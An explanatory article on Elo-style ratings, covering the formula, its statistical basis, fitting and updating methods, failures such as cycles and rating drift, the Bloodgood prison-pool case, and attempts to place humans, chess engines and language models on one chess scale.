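# Comparing skill and intelligence across chess and other domains with Elo-style ratings

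## What a chess rating measures

An Elo rating is a number that represents a player's strength at a game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physicist at Marquette University and a strong amateur chess player, began developing the method in 1959 for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) described the system as suitable for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs. Others have since applied it to football teams, online games and AI models.

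Ratings are also the usual measure of how far machines have surpassed people at chess. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* puts Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2804 on FIDE's list for December 2026. Stockfish 18, a chess engine (a program that plays chess), was rated 3612 in February on the list that Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, posted for a group that tests engines against each other. Stockfish's lead is therefore about 800 points, and TechSpot gives nearly the same figure, using a Stockfish rating of 3653 and Carlsen's peak. Whether this lead can be converted into an equal one in medicine, programming or scientific research depends on what a rating point is.

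### From a lead in points to an expected score

A win at chess counts 1, a draw one half, a loss 0. The expected score E is the share of the points that a player should take from a given opponent. For a player who leads by d rating points,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is the formula in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) with the difference of the two ratings written as d. Take a lead of 100 points. Then 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64% of the points. At 200 points the power of ten is 0.316 and the score 76%. At 400 it is exactly one tenth, which makes the score 1/1.1, or 91%: ten points to the stronger player for every one to the weaker.

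FIDE calculates ratings from a table in its regulations (FIDE, 2023) rather than from the formula. The table's values follow the normal distribution.

| Lead in points | Expected score by the formula | Odds in points | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 92% |
| 600 | 97% | 32 to 1 | 98% |
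| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 | 100% |

The two curves are nearly the same for the rating gaps found in most games, but they diverge at the very large gaps that arise with engines. At a gap of 800 points, the formula predicts that the weaker player will score one point in about 100 games, while the bell curve behind the table predicts one in about 430. Real results may not match either curve. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared predictions with results and found that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points.

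An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who wins 64 games in a hundred and loses 36 scores 64%, as does one who wins 28 and draws 72, and the formula treats the two alike. "Ten to one" therefore means ten points to one, which is the same as ten wins to one only in a game without draws.

### Differences of ratings and ratios of strengths

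The formula rests on a statistical model older than Elo's work. The model gives every player a positive number, called their strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A beats B is a / (a + b), so the odds of A winning are a to b. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this in 1929 as a way to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else equally often. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls the paper an isolated excursion far ahead of its time; the field was then mostly inactive for some 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, unaware of Zermelo's work, rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) also traces it into psychology, where Duncan Luce's name is sometimes added for his 1959 work. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games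 and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) describes Elo's system as essentially the same model, with ratings that change as new results come in.

A player with rating R has strength 10^(R/400). If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B and strengths a and b, then dividing the top and bottom of a / (a + b) by a gives 1 / (1 + b/a), where b/a = 10^((R_B − R_A)/400). This is Elo's formula again, so ratings and strengths make identical predictions. Strengths make up the win-odds scale. The chess site Lichess also explains Elo's formula this way, saying that two players' expected points are in proportion to their "qualities", its word for strengths.

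Players rated 2000, 2400 and 2800 are evenly spaced on the rating scale, but their strengths are 100,000, one million and ten million. Both scales give the same predictions, so no game of chess could show that one is right and the other wrong. For the same reason, a rising series of ratings cannot by itself settle whether skill has grown steadily or exponentially. Bradley and Terry advised anyone who wanted to consider differences to take logarithms of the strengths first, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints. This is sound advice for comparing estimates, but it gives no reason to think that the logarithm is the true quantity of skill.

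When rating differences are added, the corresponding odds are multiplied. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 above C, then A's odds against C are 3.16 times 3.16, or 10 to 1. Ratings can therefore predict the result between two players who have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

### What people choose and what results decide

The best human's chess rating is near 2800 by convention. Adding 1,000 to every rating on a list would leave the differences between ratings, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Jerdee and Newman note the same freedom in their version of the model, where results alone cannot determine the scores until somebody picks a zero. This can be done by fixing the rating of a single player or program, called the anchor, or by fixing an average. Elo aimed to have the median member of the American federation at 1500.

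The 400 is also a convention. The federation already had a rougher system, by Kenneth Harkness, with classes of players 200 points wide. In an interview with Badger Chess (1982), Elo recalled keeping the general look of that scale to avoid confusing people, while giving the rating differences a meaning they had lacked. In his University at Buffalo lecture notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Kenneth Regan guesses how this led to 400. A score of exactly 75% requires an exponent of 0.477 in the formula. Rounding the exponent to 0.5 raises the score only to 76%, and if 0.5 represents one class of 200 points, the divisor is 400. Any other divisor would stretch or shrink all the ratings without changing the predictions. Jerdee and Newman use base e and no divisor, so one of their units is worth about 174 Elo points.

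The gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other, so it can be checked against actual games and found wrong. By 2023, results no longer matched the predictions in FIDE's tables, mainly among players rated below 2000. On 1 March 2024, FIDE therefore compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, which kept players in the same order but reduced the gaps between them. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, and one rated 1500 moved to 1700. The gap between those two shrank from 500 points to 300, and the stronger player's predicted score fell from 95% to 85%.

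The claim holds within a pool, the set of players whose results against each other determine the ratings on one list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 in two pools, with 4093 points in Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces. The 264-point difference does not measure anything about Stockfish, because the lists use different games, opponents and zero points. The gaps within each list are much more similar. Stockfish leads the engine Renegade 1.3.0 by 116 points on the Fischer Random list and by 121 on the Chess324 list.

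Comparing ratings across sports makes no sense. Nate Silver's ratings of American football teams started all 32 teams at 1500, and the Buffalo Bills were at 1704 when the University at Buffalo notes were written. Regan, who has a FIDE rating of 2372, remarks that this does not put a chess master above the Bills. The 800-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is also somewhat suspect, because Carlsen's rating comes from games among humans and Stockfish's from games among engines.

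A rating also depends on what counts as one contest. In chess this is normally a game, but in medicine someone would have to define it, and the choice can greatly affect the ratings. Suppose a machine diagnoses every patient correctly and a doctor diagnoses 90% correctly. If each patient is a contest, with a draw when both are right, the machine wins 10% of the time and draws the rest. Its score is 55%, which gives it a lead of 35 points, the largest possible against this doctor. If a contest is instead a run of 100 patients, won by whoever makes fewer mistakes, the doctor can at best draw, by getting all 100 right. This happens about once in 38,000 runs if the cases are independent, so the machine's lead grows to about 1,950 points, although neither has changed in how well it diagnoses patients.

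### "Twice as good"

Elo adopted the psychologist S. S. Stevens's way of classifying scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. The numbers on football shirts are the lowest kind, and only tell players apart. An ordinal scale gives an order, such as the finishing places in a race, but not the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a zero that isn't arbitrary, as weight and temperature in kelvin do.

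Elo put chess ratings on an interval scale, so the ratio between two ratings has no meaning. Carlsen's 2804 is twice a club player's 1402, but adding 1,000 to both would change the ratio to 1.58 without changing the predicted results. On the win-odds scale, Carlsen has about 3,200 times the club player's strength, meaning that the formula predicts he would score about 3,200 points for each point the club player scores. "Twice as good" could mean having 2-to-1 odds in a single game, which takes a lead of 120 rating points. In a best-of-three match with no draws, the same lead would give odds of almost 3 to 1. "Twice as good" could also mean needing half the thinking time for the same results. These definitions give different answers about who is twice as good as whom, so a claim that one player is "twice as good at chess" as another is neither true nor false until the speaker chooses a definition.

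The equal steps of an interval scale are equal in only one respect, which for chess ratings is predicted results. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) points out that a lead of 150 points predicts a score of about 70% anywhere on the list. An extra pawn is also worth about 150 points for players near 2000, but it hardly matters for a beginner and nearly decides the game for Carlsen. Equal rating gains do not seem to take equal effort either, since going from 2610 to 2640 looks harder than going from 2210 to 2240. Treating a rating point as a unit of knowledge or difficulty therefore requires further evidence.

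### Performance, skill and intelligence

A performance is what a player does in one contest or event. Performances vary, and Elo wanted ratings because a ranking from a single event is not always reliable. FIDE does not publish a rating based on fewer than five games. The December 2026 list shows how much an event result and a rating can differ. Alireza Firouzja won a tournament in Budapest and $80,000 but lost one point in classical chess, partly because the event included faster games that do not count towards that list. Carlsen lost 19 points in the same month and remained first, Sportal.bg reports.

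A rating estimates a player's lasting skill at a certain kind of contest, a narrower kind than the word "chess" suggests. FIDE requires at least two hours per player, assuming a 60-move game, when either player is rated 2400 or more. The list that has Stockfish at 3612 is based on games with ten minutes per player plus five seconds per move. A player may well be better at one of these time limits than at the other, in which case the two ratings should differ.

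Intelligence, in the ordinary sense of an ability that helps with many kinds of problems, is even further from what a chess rating measures. Regan compares a chess rating, as a measure of skill, to a student's grade average, but a grade average draws on several subjects, whereas a chess rating draws only on chess results. Schools also intend grade averages to predict success outside school, though the University at Buffalo notes appear to question whether they do. A high chess rating may go together with other abilities in humans, who learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else, but researchers have to establish that separately. Stockfish has no abilities outside chess, so it could not read a patient's notes or fix a program however high its rating.

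## Computing ratings and checking that one number is enough

Every rating list starts as a table of how many games each pair of players played and how many points each side scored. Computing the list means finding the ratings that best fit this table. Testers of chess engines can fit all the ratings in one calculation, because a given version of a program stays equally strong over time. People improve and decline, so chess federations adjust players' ratings after each game or event. Both methods give every player a rating even when one number per player can't describe the results, so it is also necessary to check the ratings against the results of particular pairs.

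### Fitting a whole list at once

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A won seven games against B and lost three. If A's expected score is E, the probability of this record is proportional to E^7 × (1 − E)^3, which is largest at E = 0.7. A's estimated lead is therefore 147 points.

For a whole pool, we maximise the product of such terms over all pairs. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved that at the best fit, each player's expected points, summed over all their games, equal the points they actually scored. A computer can therefore find the ratings by starting everyone at the same rating, then repeatedly raising the ratings of players who scored more than predicted and lowering those of players who scored less, until the totals match.

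Counting a draw as half a win for each side keeps the calculation this simple. Jerdee and Newman mention other versions of the Bradley–Terry model that treat a draw as a separate outcome. Predicting how often a player will win, and not just how many points they will score, requires one of these versions.

The calculation works only if a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all three are linked. No chain leads to a player who has won every game, because nobody has beaten them. Suppose A has beaten B in all of ten games. The probability of that record is 39% if A's lead is 400 points, 91% if it is 800 and 99% if it is 1,200. A larger lead always fits the record better, so the estimate of A's rating grows without limit. A single draw among the ten games would stop this and put the lead at about 512 points. The same failure can affect whole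 groups. If five grandmasters beat five beginners in every game, the gap between the groups has no finite estimate, even though the results within each group may be ordinary.

To avoid this, Jerdee and Newman add a prior, an assumption about how ratings are spread in the pool before any results come in. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 123 Elo points (converting their units at 174 points each). It makes very high ratings improbable, which offsets the effect of an unbroken run of wins. With this prior, ten wins out of ten give A a lead of 284 points over B, and a hundred out of a hundred give 583. But if the prior's standard deviation is doubled, the lead after the same ten wins rises to 460. An unbeaten player's rating therefore depends partly on the statistician's choice of prior, and we can conclude from the results only that the lead is probably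 large.

### Updating after each game

Federations use a simpler rule. After a game, a player's new rating is

R' = R + k(S − E)

where R is the old rating, S is the score (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected score, and k sets how far one result can move the rating. Balduzzi and colleagues show that each update is a small step of the same kind that the full calculation takes, based on one game instead of all of them. Elo's own values for k were 16 and 32.

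A player rated 2000 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2200. With k at 32, the weaker player gains 24 points for a win, gains 8 for a draw, and loses 8 for a loss. If both players have the same k, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction, so their combined rating stays the same.

A large k corrects errors quickly but makes ratings noisy. Suppose a player's skill never changes and they meet only correctly rated opponents of the same strength, without draws. With k at 32, a small error in the rating halves in about 15 games, but luck in individual results keeps the rating varying with a standard deviation of about 53 points. With k at 16, the standard deviation falls to 37 points, but halving an error takes 30 games. The best k therefore depends on how fast the player's skill is likely to change and how much is already known about it.

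For this reason the Ratings Committee of the American federation proposed a sliding k, larger for players with low ratings or few games. The committee described k as a measure of how uncertain a player's rating was before the event. In *Glicko-Boost*, Glickman describes Glicko, a system he invented in the mid-1990s that takes this idea further. It gives every player a rating and a "ratings deviation", which measures the rating's uncertainty. Players with a large deviation typically gain or lose many points at a time.

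### The margin of error

For a match without draws, the standard error of the estimated rating lead is about 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) points, where n is the number of games and p is the stronger side's share of the points. An even match of 100 games has a standard error of 35 points, so the 95% margin is 68 points either way. After 10,000 games, the margin is 7 points. If half the games are drawn, results vary less, so the standard error after 100 games is 25 points.

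Lopsided matches are a poor way to measure a rating gap. If one side takes 99 points out of 100, the standard error is 175 points, five times that of an even match, because the estimate depends on the single game that went the other way. It is better to measure a gap of 800 points through a series of players in between, each a little stronger than the last. The errors along the series also add up, but more slowly than the gaps do.

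US Chess, the American federation, publishes ratings without such a margin, though its committee has spent years working on a suitable measure. US Chess reports that in February 2024 the committee proposed calculating a separate performance rating for each of a player's tournaments in the last three years and reporting how much these vary, with more weight on recent events. This would identify erratic players, but it wouldn't quite measure the uncertainty of the rating, because a player whose results vary widely between events can still have a precisely known average after 300 games.

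Ratings also become less certain over time. According to Glickman (2026), in *Ratings Committee Report*, when a player returns after many years with a rating based on hundreds of old games, the current system treats that rating as highly reliable and adjusts it slowly to new results. The committee is considering counting fewer of the old games, which would let the rating change faster.

### Testing whether the gaps add up

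A small margin of error shows that there were many games, but not that one number per player can describe the results. The fit only matches each player's total points, so very different results between particular pairs can produce the same ratings. The test is whether the gap between players A and C, estimated from their own games, roughly equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

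Suppose A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Each score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a rating lead of 191 points. The model multiplies the odds and adds the leads, so it predicts that A will score 90% against C, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a lead of 382 points. A and C can then play each other to test this prediction.

| A's actual score against C | Lead in those games alone | What it would mean |
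|---|---|---|
| 97% | 604 points | A is stronger against C than the chain through B predicts |
| 90% | 382 points | One number per player is enough for these three |
| 80% | 241 points | The order holds, but the chain overstates the distance |
| 50% | 0 points | A and C are level, although both results against B favour A |
| 40% | −70 points | The three form a cycle, and no order fits |

The test needs many games. If each pair plays 100 games and A scores 80% against C, the shortfall is 141 points, but the standard error of the whole comparison is 71, so the shortfall could still be due to chance. With 1,000 games per pair, the same shortfall would be more than six standard errors, and something would have to be wrong with the model.

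If other players show the same pattern, so that every chain of two 75% scores ends in 80%, a different curve from rating gap to expected score would repair the predictions, and each player would still need only one number. Pure chance in a game, which Jerdee and Newman model with a separate parameter, could produce this pattern because even the best player would lose some games. FIDE had a similar problem before the 2024 compression, because over a decade ratings had spread too far apart for favourites to reach their expected scores. But if some chains fall short of the predicted score and others exceed it, no curve can fix them all.

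Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a full table of win probabilities. For any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A must add up to zero. In the example, the sum in rating points is 191 + 191 − 382 = 0 if A scores the predicted 90% against C, but 191 + 191 − 241 = 141 if A scores 80%. If the sum is zero for every set of three players, one rating per player predicts every pair correctly.

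### A player who beats everyone and comes second

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that failures of addition can put players in the wrong order, as well as distort the distances between them. They call a game transitive if, whenever A is the favourite against B and B is the favourite against C, A is also the favourite against C. A transitive game has a correct order, but Elo ratings can still get it wrong.

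Among three hypothetical players who meet equally often, Anna wins 55% of her games against Ben and 55% against Carl, while Ben wins 95% of his against Carl. Anna is the favourite against both opponents, so she should come first. But over one game against each opponent, she averages 1.10 points and Ben averages 1.40 (0.45 from Anna and 0.95 from Carl). The fitted ratings match these totals, so they put Ben 77 points ahead of Anna, which implies that he will score 61% against her. He actually scores 45%. More games would not fix this error, because it comes from the model rather than the sample.

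Ben takes more points overall, so a tournament could reasonably give him first prize. But a rating is supposed to predict the score between two players, and for Anna and Ben it predicts the wrong winner.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v. The logarithm of player 1's odds against player 2 is then u₁v₂ − v₁u₂. If everyone's v is 1, this is u₁ − u₂, the ordinary Elo model. If the v values are positive but differ, the ratio u/v determines the order of the players, and the v values stretch or shrink the gaps between particular pairs. Anna's near-even results against both strong and weak opponents then fit exactly if her v is much smaller than Ben's or Carl's. In tests on results from real games, the method predicted matches considerably better than Elo ratings did. However, it no longer gives one distance between players that holds against all opponents.

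### Cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. All three get the same Elo rating, so the predicted score for every pairing is 50%, even though the same option always wins that pairing. No other ratings would give better predictions, since any ranking would put some option above one that beats it.

Real players form cycles as well. Balduzzi and colleagues examined seven variants of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the variants, one that relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that relied on a policy network, which suggests moves.

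| Pairing | Actual score of the first | Elo prediction | Prediction with two more numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended model keeps the rating and adds two numbers per player that describe which opponents the player does unusually well or badly against. It predicts the right favourite in all three pairings. Some of this improvement is expected, because a model with three numbers per player can fit eight programs more closely than one with a single number.

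How much cycles matter depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues mention them in the computer games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but note that for many players the order still seems to hold. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites cycles even in data from human chess play. An Elo list can still be useful when cycles are rare or weak, because it averages over them. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict the result of a pairing that is part of a strong cycle.

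Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. When one rating per player fits every pair, adding a copy of a player doesn't change the other players' ratings. But if a second rock joins rock, paper and scissors, paper gains an opponent it always beats and scissors gains one it always loses to. The fit then puts paper 92 points above rock and 183 above scissors, which predicts that paper will score 74% against scissors, even though paper always loses to scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* reports that the copies need only perform similarly to the original, and that the prediction error can rise quickly as they are added. This matters in practice for pools of AI programs, where many entrants may be slightly different versions of the same system.

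### Superhuman Go programs and their weak opponents

The most striking cycle involves KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when it looked ahead far enough to play at a superhuman level.

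By the Elo formula, the new programs' 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. Adding that to KataGo's lead over people would rank the new programs as by far the best Go players in the world, but they lose even to amateurs. They had learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudges but amateurs do not. As a result, amateurs beat the new programs, which beat KataGo, which beats amateurs.

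KataGo's high rating correctly described its results against opponents who were trying to play good Go in general. It did not measure how KataGo would do against an opponent looking for its particular weakness, because the pool contained no such opponent. Human experts have also learned the strategy that exploits this weakness and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, so it is no longer true that these programs beat every human.

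KataGo's developers later added training against the attack, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites a post saying that the program should now be partially resistant to it. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. Other researchers tried a different kind of neural network. Even if a defence stops one known strategy, a newly trained opponent may find another. When others have a reason to defeat a program, its worst result against any opponent may matter more than the average that a rating summarises.

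### Ratings that drift

A player's rating can also change while their skill stays the same. Suppose a junior rated 1200 has improved to a true strength of 1600 and plays someone correctly rated 1600. The formula predicts that the junior will score 9%, but the two are now equally strong, so the junior scores 50% on average. With k at 32, the opponent loses an average of 13 points per game. When many juniors improve faster than their ratings rise, they take points from everyone else. The American federation's Ratings Committee named this as one of the main problems caused by a large influx of school players.

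Its remedy was to award bonus points to players who do much better in an event than expected. These points do not come out of anyone else's rating, so they offset some of the drain. An older device is the rating floor, a level below which a player's rating cannot fall. When a player at the floor loses a game, the winner gains points but the loser's rating stays the same, which adds points to the pool.

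Small changes to such rules shift ratings across the whole list. US ratings fell from the mid-1990s to 2000, after the federation lowered the floors by 100 points without adding anything to offset it, and began to rise again under a new system in 2001. The committee aims to keep ratings near their level at the end of 1997. It checks this by tracking active players aged 35 to 45, a group that excludes fast-improving juniors. It twice made bonus points easier to earn, starting in 2023. Glickman reports a modest recovery in 2026, but ratings are still below the target, and the gap between the top and bottom of the pool may be widening.

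A player rated 2000 in 1997 and one rated 2000 in 2026 may therefore not be equally good. The committee's check reduces the problem, but it assumes that 40-year-old players today are about as strong as 40-year-olds were then. If chess players have become better, perhaps by training with engines, the check would remove that improvement from the ratings.

Converting ratings from one pool to another can introduce further errors. After FIDE's change in March 2024, US Chess adopted a new formula for converting FIDE ratings to its own, but later found that it typically gave ratings about 200 points too high. The corrected formula converts FIDE ratings of 1400 and 2000 to about 1120 and 2060. The gap between the two players grows from 600 points to about 940, which raises the stronger player's predicted score from 97% to 99.6%.

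### The prison pool

Claude Bloodgood's case shows how far a rating can go wrong in a pool of players who rarely play outsiders. He was serving a life sentence in Virginia and organised chess tournaments in prison. He had once been the rating statistician of the state's chess federation, so he knew the rating system well. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* gives his rating as 1873 in 1978, 2386 in 1993 and 2712 in 1996. In the five years from early 1994, he played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments.

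The Chessgames.com profile *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* ranks him second in the United States in 1996, with a rating of 2702 and wins in more than 91% of those games. Other accounts rank him lower, but his rating still made him eligible for the national championship. Some of the prison tournaments were open to outsiders, and players from Virginia who met him there thought he played more like someone rated 1700.

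A score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. For Bloodgood's rating to settle near 2700 on that score, his opponents' ratings must have averaged around 2300, which is above master level. Several other inmates did have master ratings. The ratings may have predicted results inside the prison reasonably well, since predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings. But they were a very poor measure of how these players compared with the rest of the country, which only games against outsiders could show.

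Grinberg thinks it likely that Bloodgood manipulated the rating system. Bloodgood said he had done nothing wrong and blamed the way the federation ran the system. Some inflation could have arisen without deliberate losses. Under a common rule for newcomers, someone who loses a first game to a player rated 2300 starts at 1900, even if they have only just learned how the pieces move. Further losses then pass the newcomer's surplus points to the established players. In a large pool, games against correctly rated opponents would soon expose the error, but in prison the opponents' ratings were inflated too.

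Players outside prison also benefited from the rules. According to minutes of the USCF (1996), as the federation was then known, its board discussed private tournaments in which chosen individuals gained points from players at their rating floors. In February 1996 the board barred players from gaining points against such opponents in matches and round robins. In August the federation's delegates reversed this and lowered the floors instead. *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (Lieberman, 1996) records that they also excluded prison members' ratings from the "Top 50" lists and from invitations. Another proposal, on the USCF (1996) agenda for the August meeting, would have treated the ratings of prisoners who later became regular members as if they were based on a single game, so that results against the wider pool would quickly replace them.

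## Putting humans, chess engines and language models on one chess scale

Bloodgood's prison was an extreme example of a pool of players who compete mostly among themselves. Humans also play mostly other humans, chess engines play mostly other engines, and language models mostly play each other or a few chosen programs. They all play the same game, so a small number of well-chosen contests between these groups could in principle put them on one scale. Chess is therefore the easiest domain in which to see what a comparison between pools requires.

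### Linking lists through common opponents

To link two rating lists, we need a player who appears on both. If a program is rated 2100 on list X and 2300 on list Y, we can subtract 200 from every rating on Y and compare players across the lists. The program must be equally strong on both lists, which usually means using the same version with the same thinking time. Any error in its two ratings affects every comparison between the lists. If each rating has a margin of error of 50 points, the 200-point shift has a margin of about 70, no matter how many games the other players have played.

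A second player rated on both X and Y can test the link. If this player has 2500 on X and 2600 on Y, the shift is 100 points instead of 200, so no single shift is right for both players. Lichess and FIDE ratings also don't differ by a single shift. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a ranking of language models, converts between them using survey data from the site ChessGoals.

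| Lichess Classical rating | Estimated FIDE rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2243 | 2132 | 111 |
| 2037 | 1825 | 212 |
| 1740 | 1468 | 272 |

Two players 503 points apart on Lichess are 664 points apart when their ratings are converted to FIDE's scale, which raises the stronger player's expected score from 95% to 98%. Both predictions could be right, since Lichess games are usually much shorter and may give the weaker player more chances. The survey covers only Lichess ratings from 1715 to 2500, so ChessBenchLLM gives no FIDE estimates outside that range and describes those within it as rough approximations.

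Chess.com has its own scale. Its ratings go above 3300, about 500 points higher than Carlsen's FIDE rating. In his lecture notes at the University at Buffalo, Regan estimates that Chess.com ratings are overall more than 200 points too high by FIDE's standard.

Linking people to the strongest engines is harder, because hardly anyone plays in both rating pools. A direct match would be too lopsided to measure the gap well, so the two have to be compared through weaker programs that score a reasonable share of points against both.

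ChessBenchLLM uses such programs as anchors, with ratings fixed at the level they reached on Lichess. Two of them are versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like people of a given strength. Maia-1100 learned to imitate players rated about 1100, but its own Lichess rating is 1628. A third anchor, Eubos, searches ahead and plays better with more time, so the site always gives it 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move.

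The choice of anchors can change a rating by hundreds of points. *Deep Research Report* (2026) gives a Google DeepMind chess network that plays without searching ahead a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates the same network at 2682, based on games against Stockfish at weakened settings.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

A strong engine can also be used to compare players who have no common opponents, even players from different centuries, by checking each of their moves against the one it would have made. Regan has done this for many years, partly to detect cheating. His measures include how often a player picks the engine's top choice and how much value the player's moves lose on average, scaled so that errors in lopsided positions count for less.

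For games from 2010 to 2019, a straight line relating this average loss to FIDE ratings accounted for 98.6% of the variation between groups of players. The line makes it possible to estimate someone's FIDE rating from a sample of their moves, wherever they played. Regan's method proved useful in the pandemic, when young players kept improving online but their FIDE ratings stayed the same for lack of official games. He noticed the mismatch in September 2020 and measured it later that year while monitoring a youth championship.

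The line is still fitted to ratings calculated from game results, so any distortion in those ratings also distorts the line. When Regan plotted the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice against players' ratings, he originally got a curve instead of a line, which puzzled him. After FIDE compressed the ratings below 2000 in 2024, this plot became almost perfectly straight, but the plot of average loss now curved for players below 1800. Regan believes good measures of skill should give a straight line across the whole scale. His data don't show which of the two measures should do so, so they can't fully settle which ratings are correct.

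The reference engine also has to be much stronger than the players it assesses, because when a player is nearly as strong, a disagreement may be the engine's mistake. Even with a very strong engine, counting only its first choice penalises players who pick an equally good move. Regan therefore has a second version that accepts any move of equal value. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, avoids the problem in its chess puzzles by using only positions where Stockfish finds a single best move.

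Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, combines move quality with results. For each move, Stockfish estimates how many points the player could expect after the best move and after the move played. The differences, added up over the game, are the "game point loss", or GPL. The raw Game Intelligence score is then

raw GI = points scored − GPL

Ismail rescales raw GI as GI = 157.57 + 18.55 × raw GI, which gives ordinary Lichess players an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test. The same quality of play can earn very different scores depending on the result. Before any adjustment for the opponent, a player who gives away 0.4 points in a game gets 169 for a win, 159 for a draw and 150 for a loss.

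On this measure, Bobby Fischer and Carlsen are level at 157 in elite games. Carlsen played more accurately, with an average loss of 0.66 points per game to Fischer's 0.75. The formula implies that Fischer scored about 72% and Carlsen about 63%. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors, but weaker opponents would also have made more errors. Ismail adjusts ordinary players' scores for the strength of their opponents, but not the grandmasters' scores, because he distrusts comparisons of ratings across decades. The adjustment uses Elo ratings, so the problem of separate rating pools remains with or without it.

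Ismail had to change the reference for engines, since Stockfish would detect no errors in its own moves. Ismail instead judges each engine's moves by its opponent's evaluations before and after them. The best version of Stockfish gets a GPL of −0.29 by this method, below the zero of perfect play, because its opponents misjudged the positions. Its GI score of 178 is therefore not comparable with Carlsen's GI score of 161 in world championship games. Ismail also proves that, under a certain condition, players cannot raise their expected score by choosing a move they believe to be worse. The condition can fail when the player is stronger than the reference engine, because such a player could recognise moves that the engine overvalues.

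### Language models at the board

In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle and Google DeepMind held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok lost its queen in several games. Carlsen, who commentated, estimated Grok's rating at roughly 800 and o3's at about 1200, according to The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament*. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the quality of play woeful but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

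The knockout matches had at most four games each, too few for a ranking. Kaggle based its ranking on a separate series in which every model played every other in more than 40 matches, using only text, with no tools and no legality checks on moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the resulting human-equivalent rating estimates as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok.

Later in 2025, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated o3 at its low reasoning setting by playing it against Dragon, an engine with adjustable skill. Dragon's lowest level was set at 250 points on the Chess.com scale, and each level above it added 125. The model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but received no record of the game so far. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or took ten turns of conversation without making a move.

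| Source of the estimate for o3 | Rating | What links it to human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues (low reasoning setting) | 758 | Dragon's levels, as estimated for Chess.com |
| Carlsen | about 1200 | His impression of the games |
| ChessBenchLLM | 1334 | Anchor programs with Lichess ratings |
| Kaggle | 1686 | Kaggle's own conversion |

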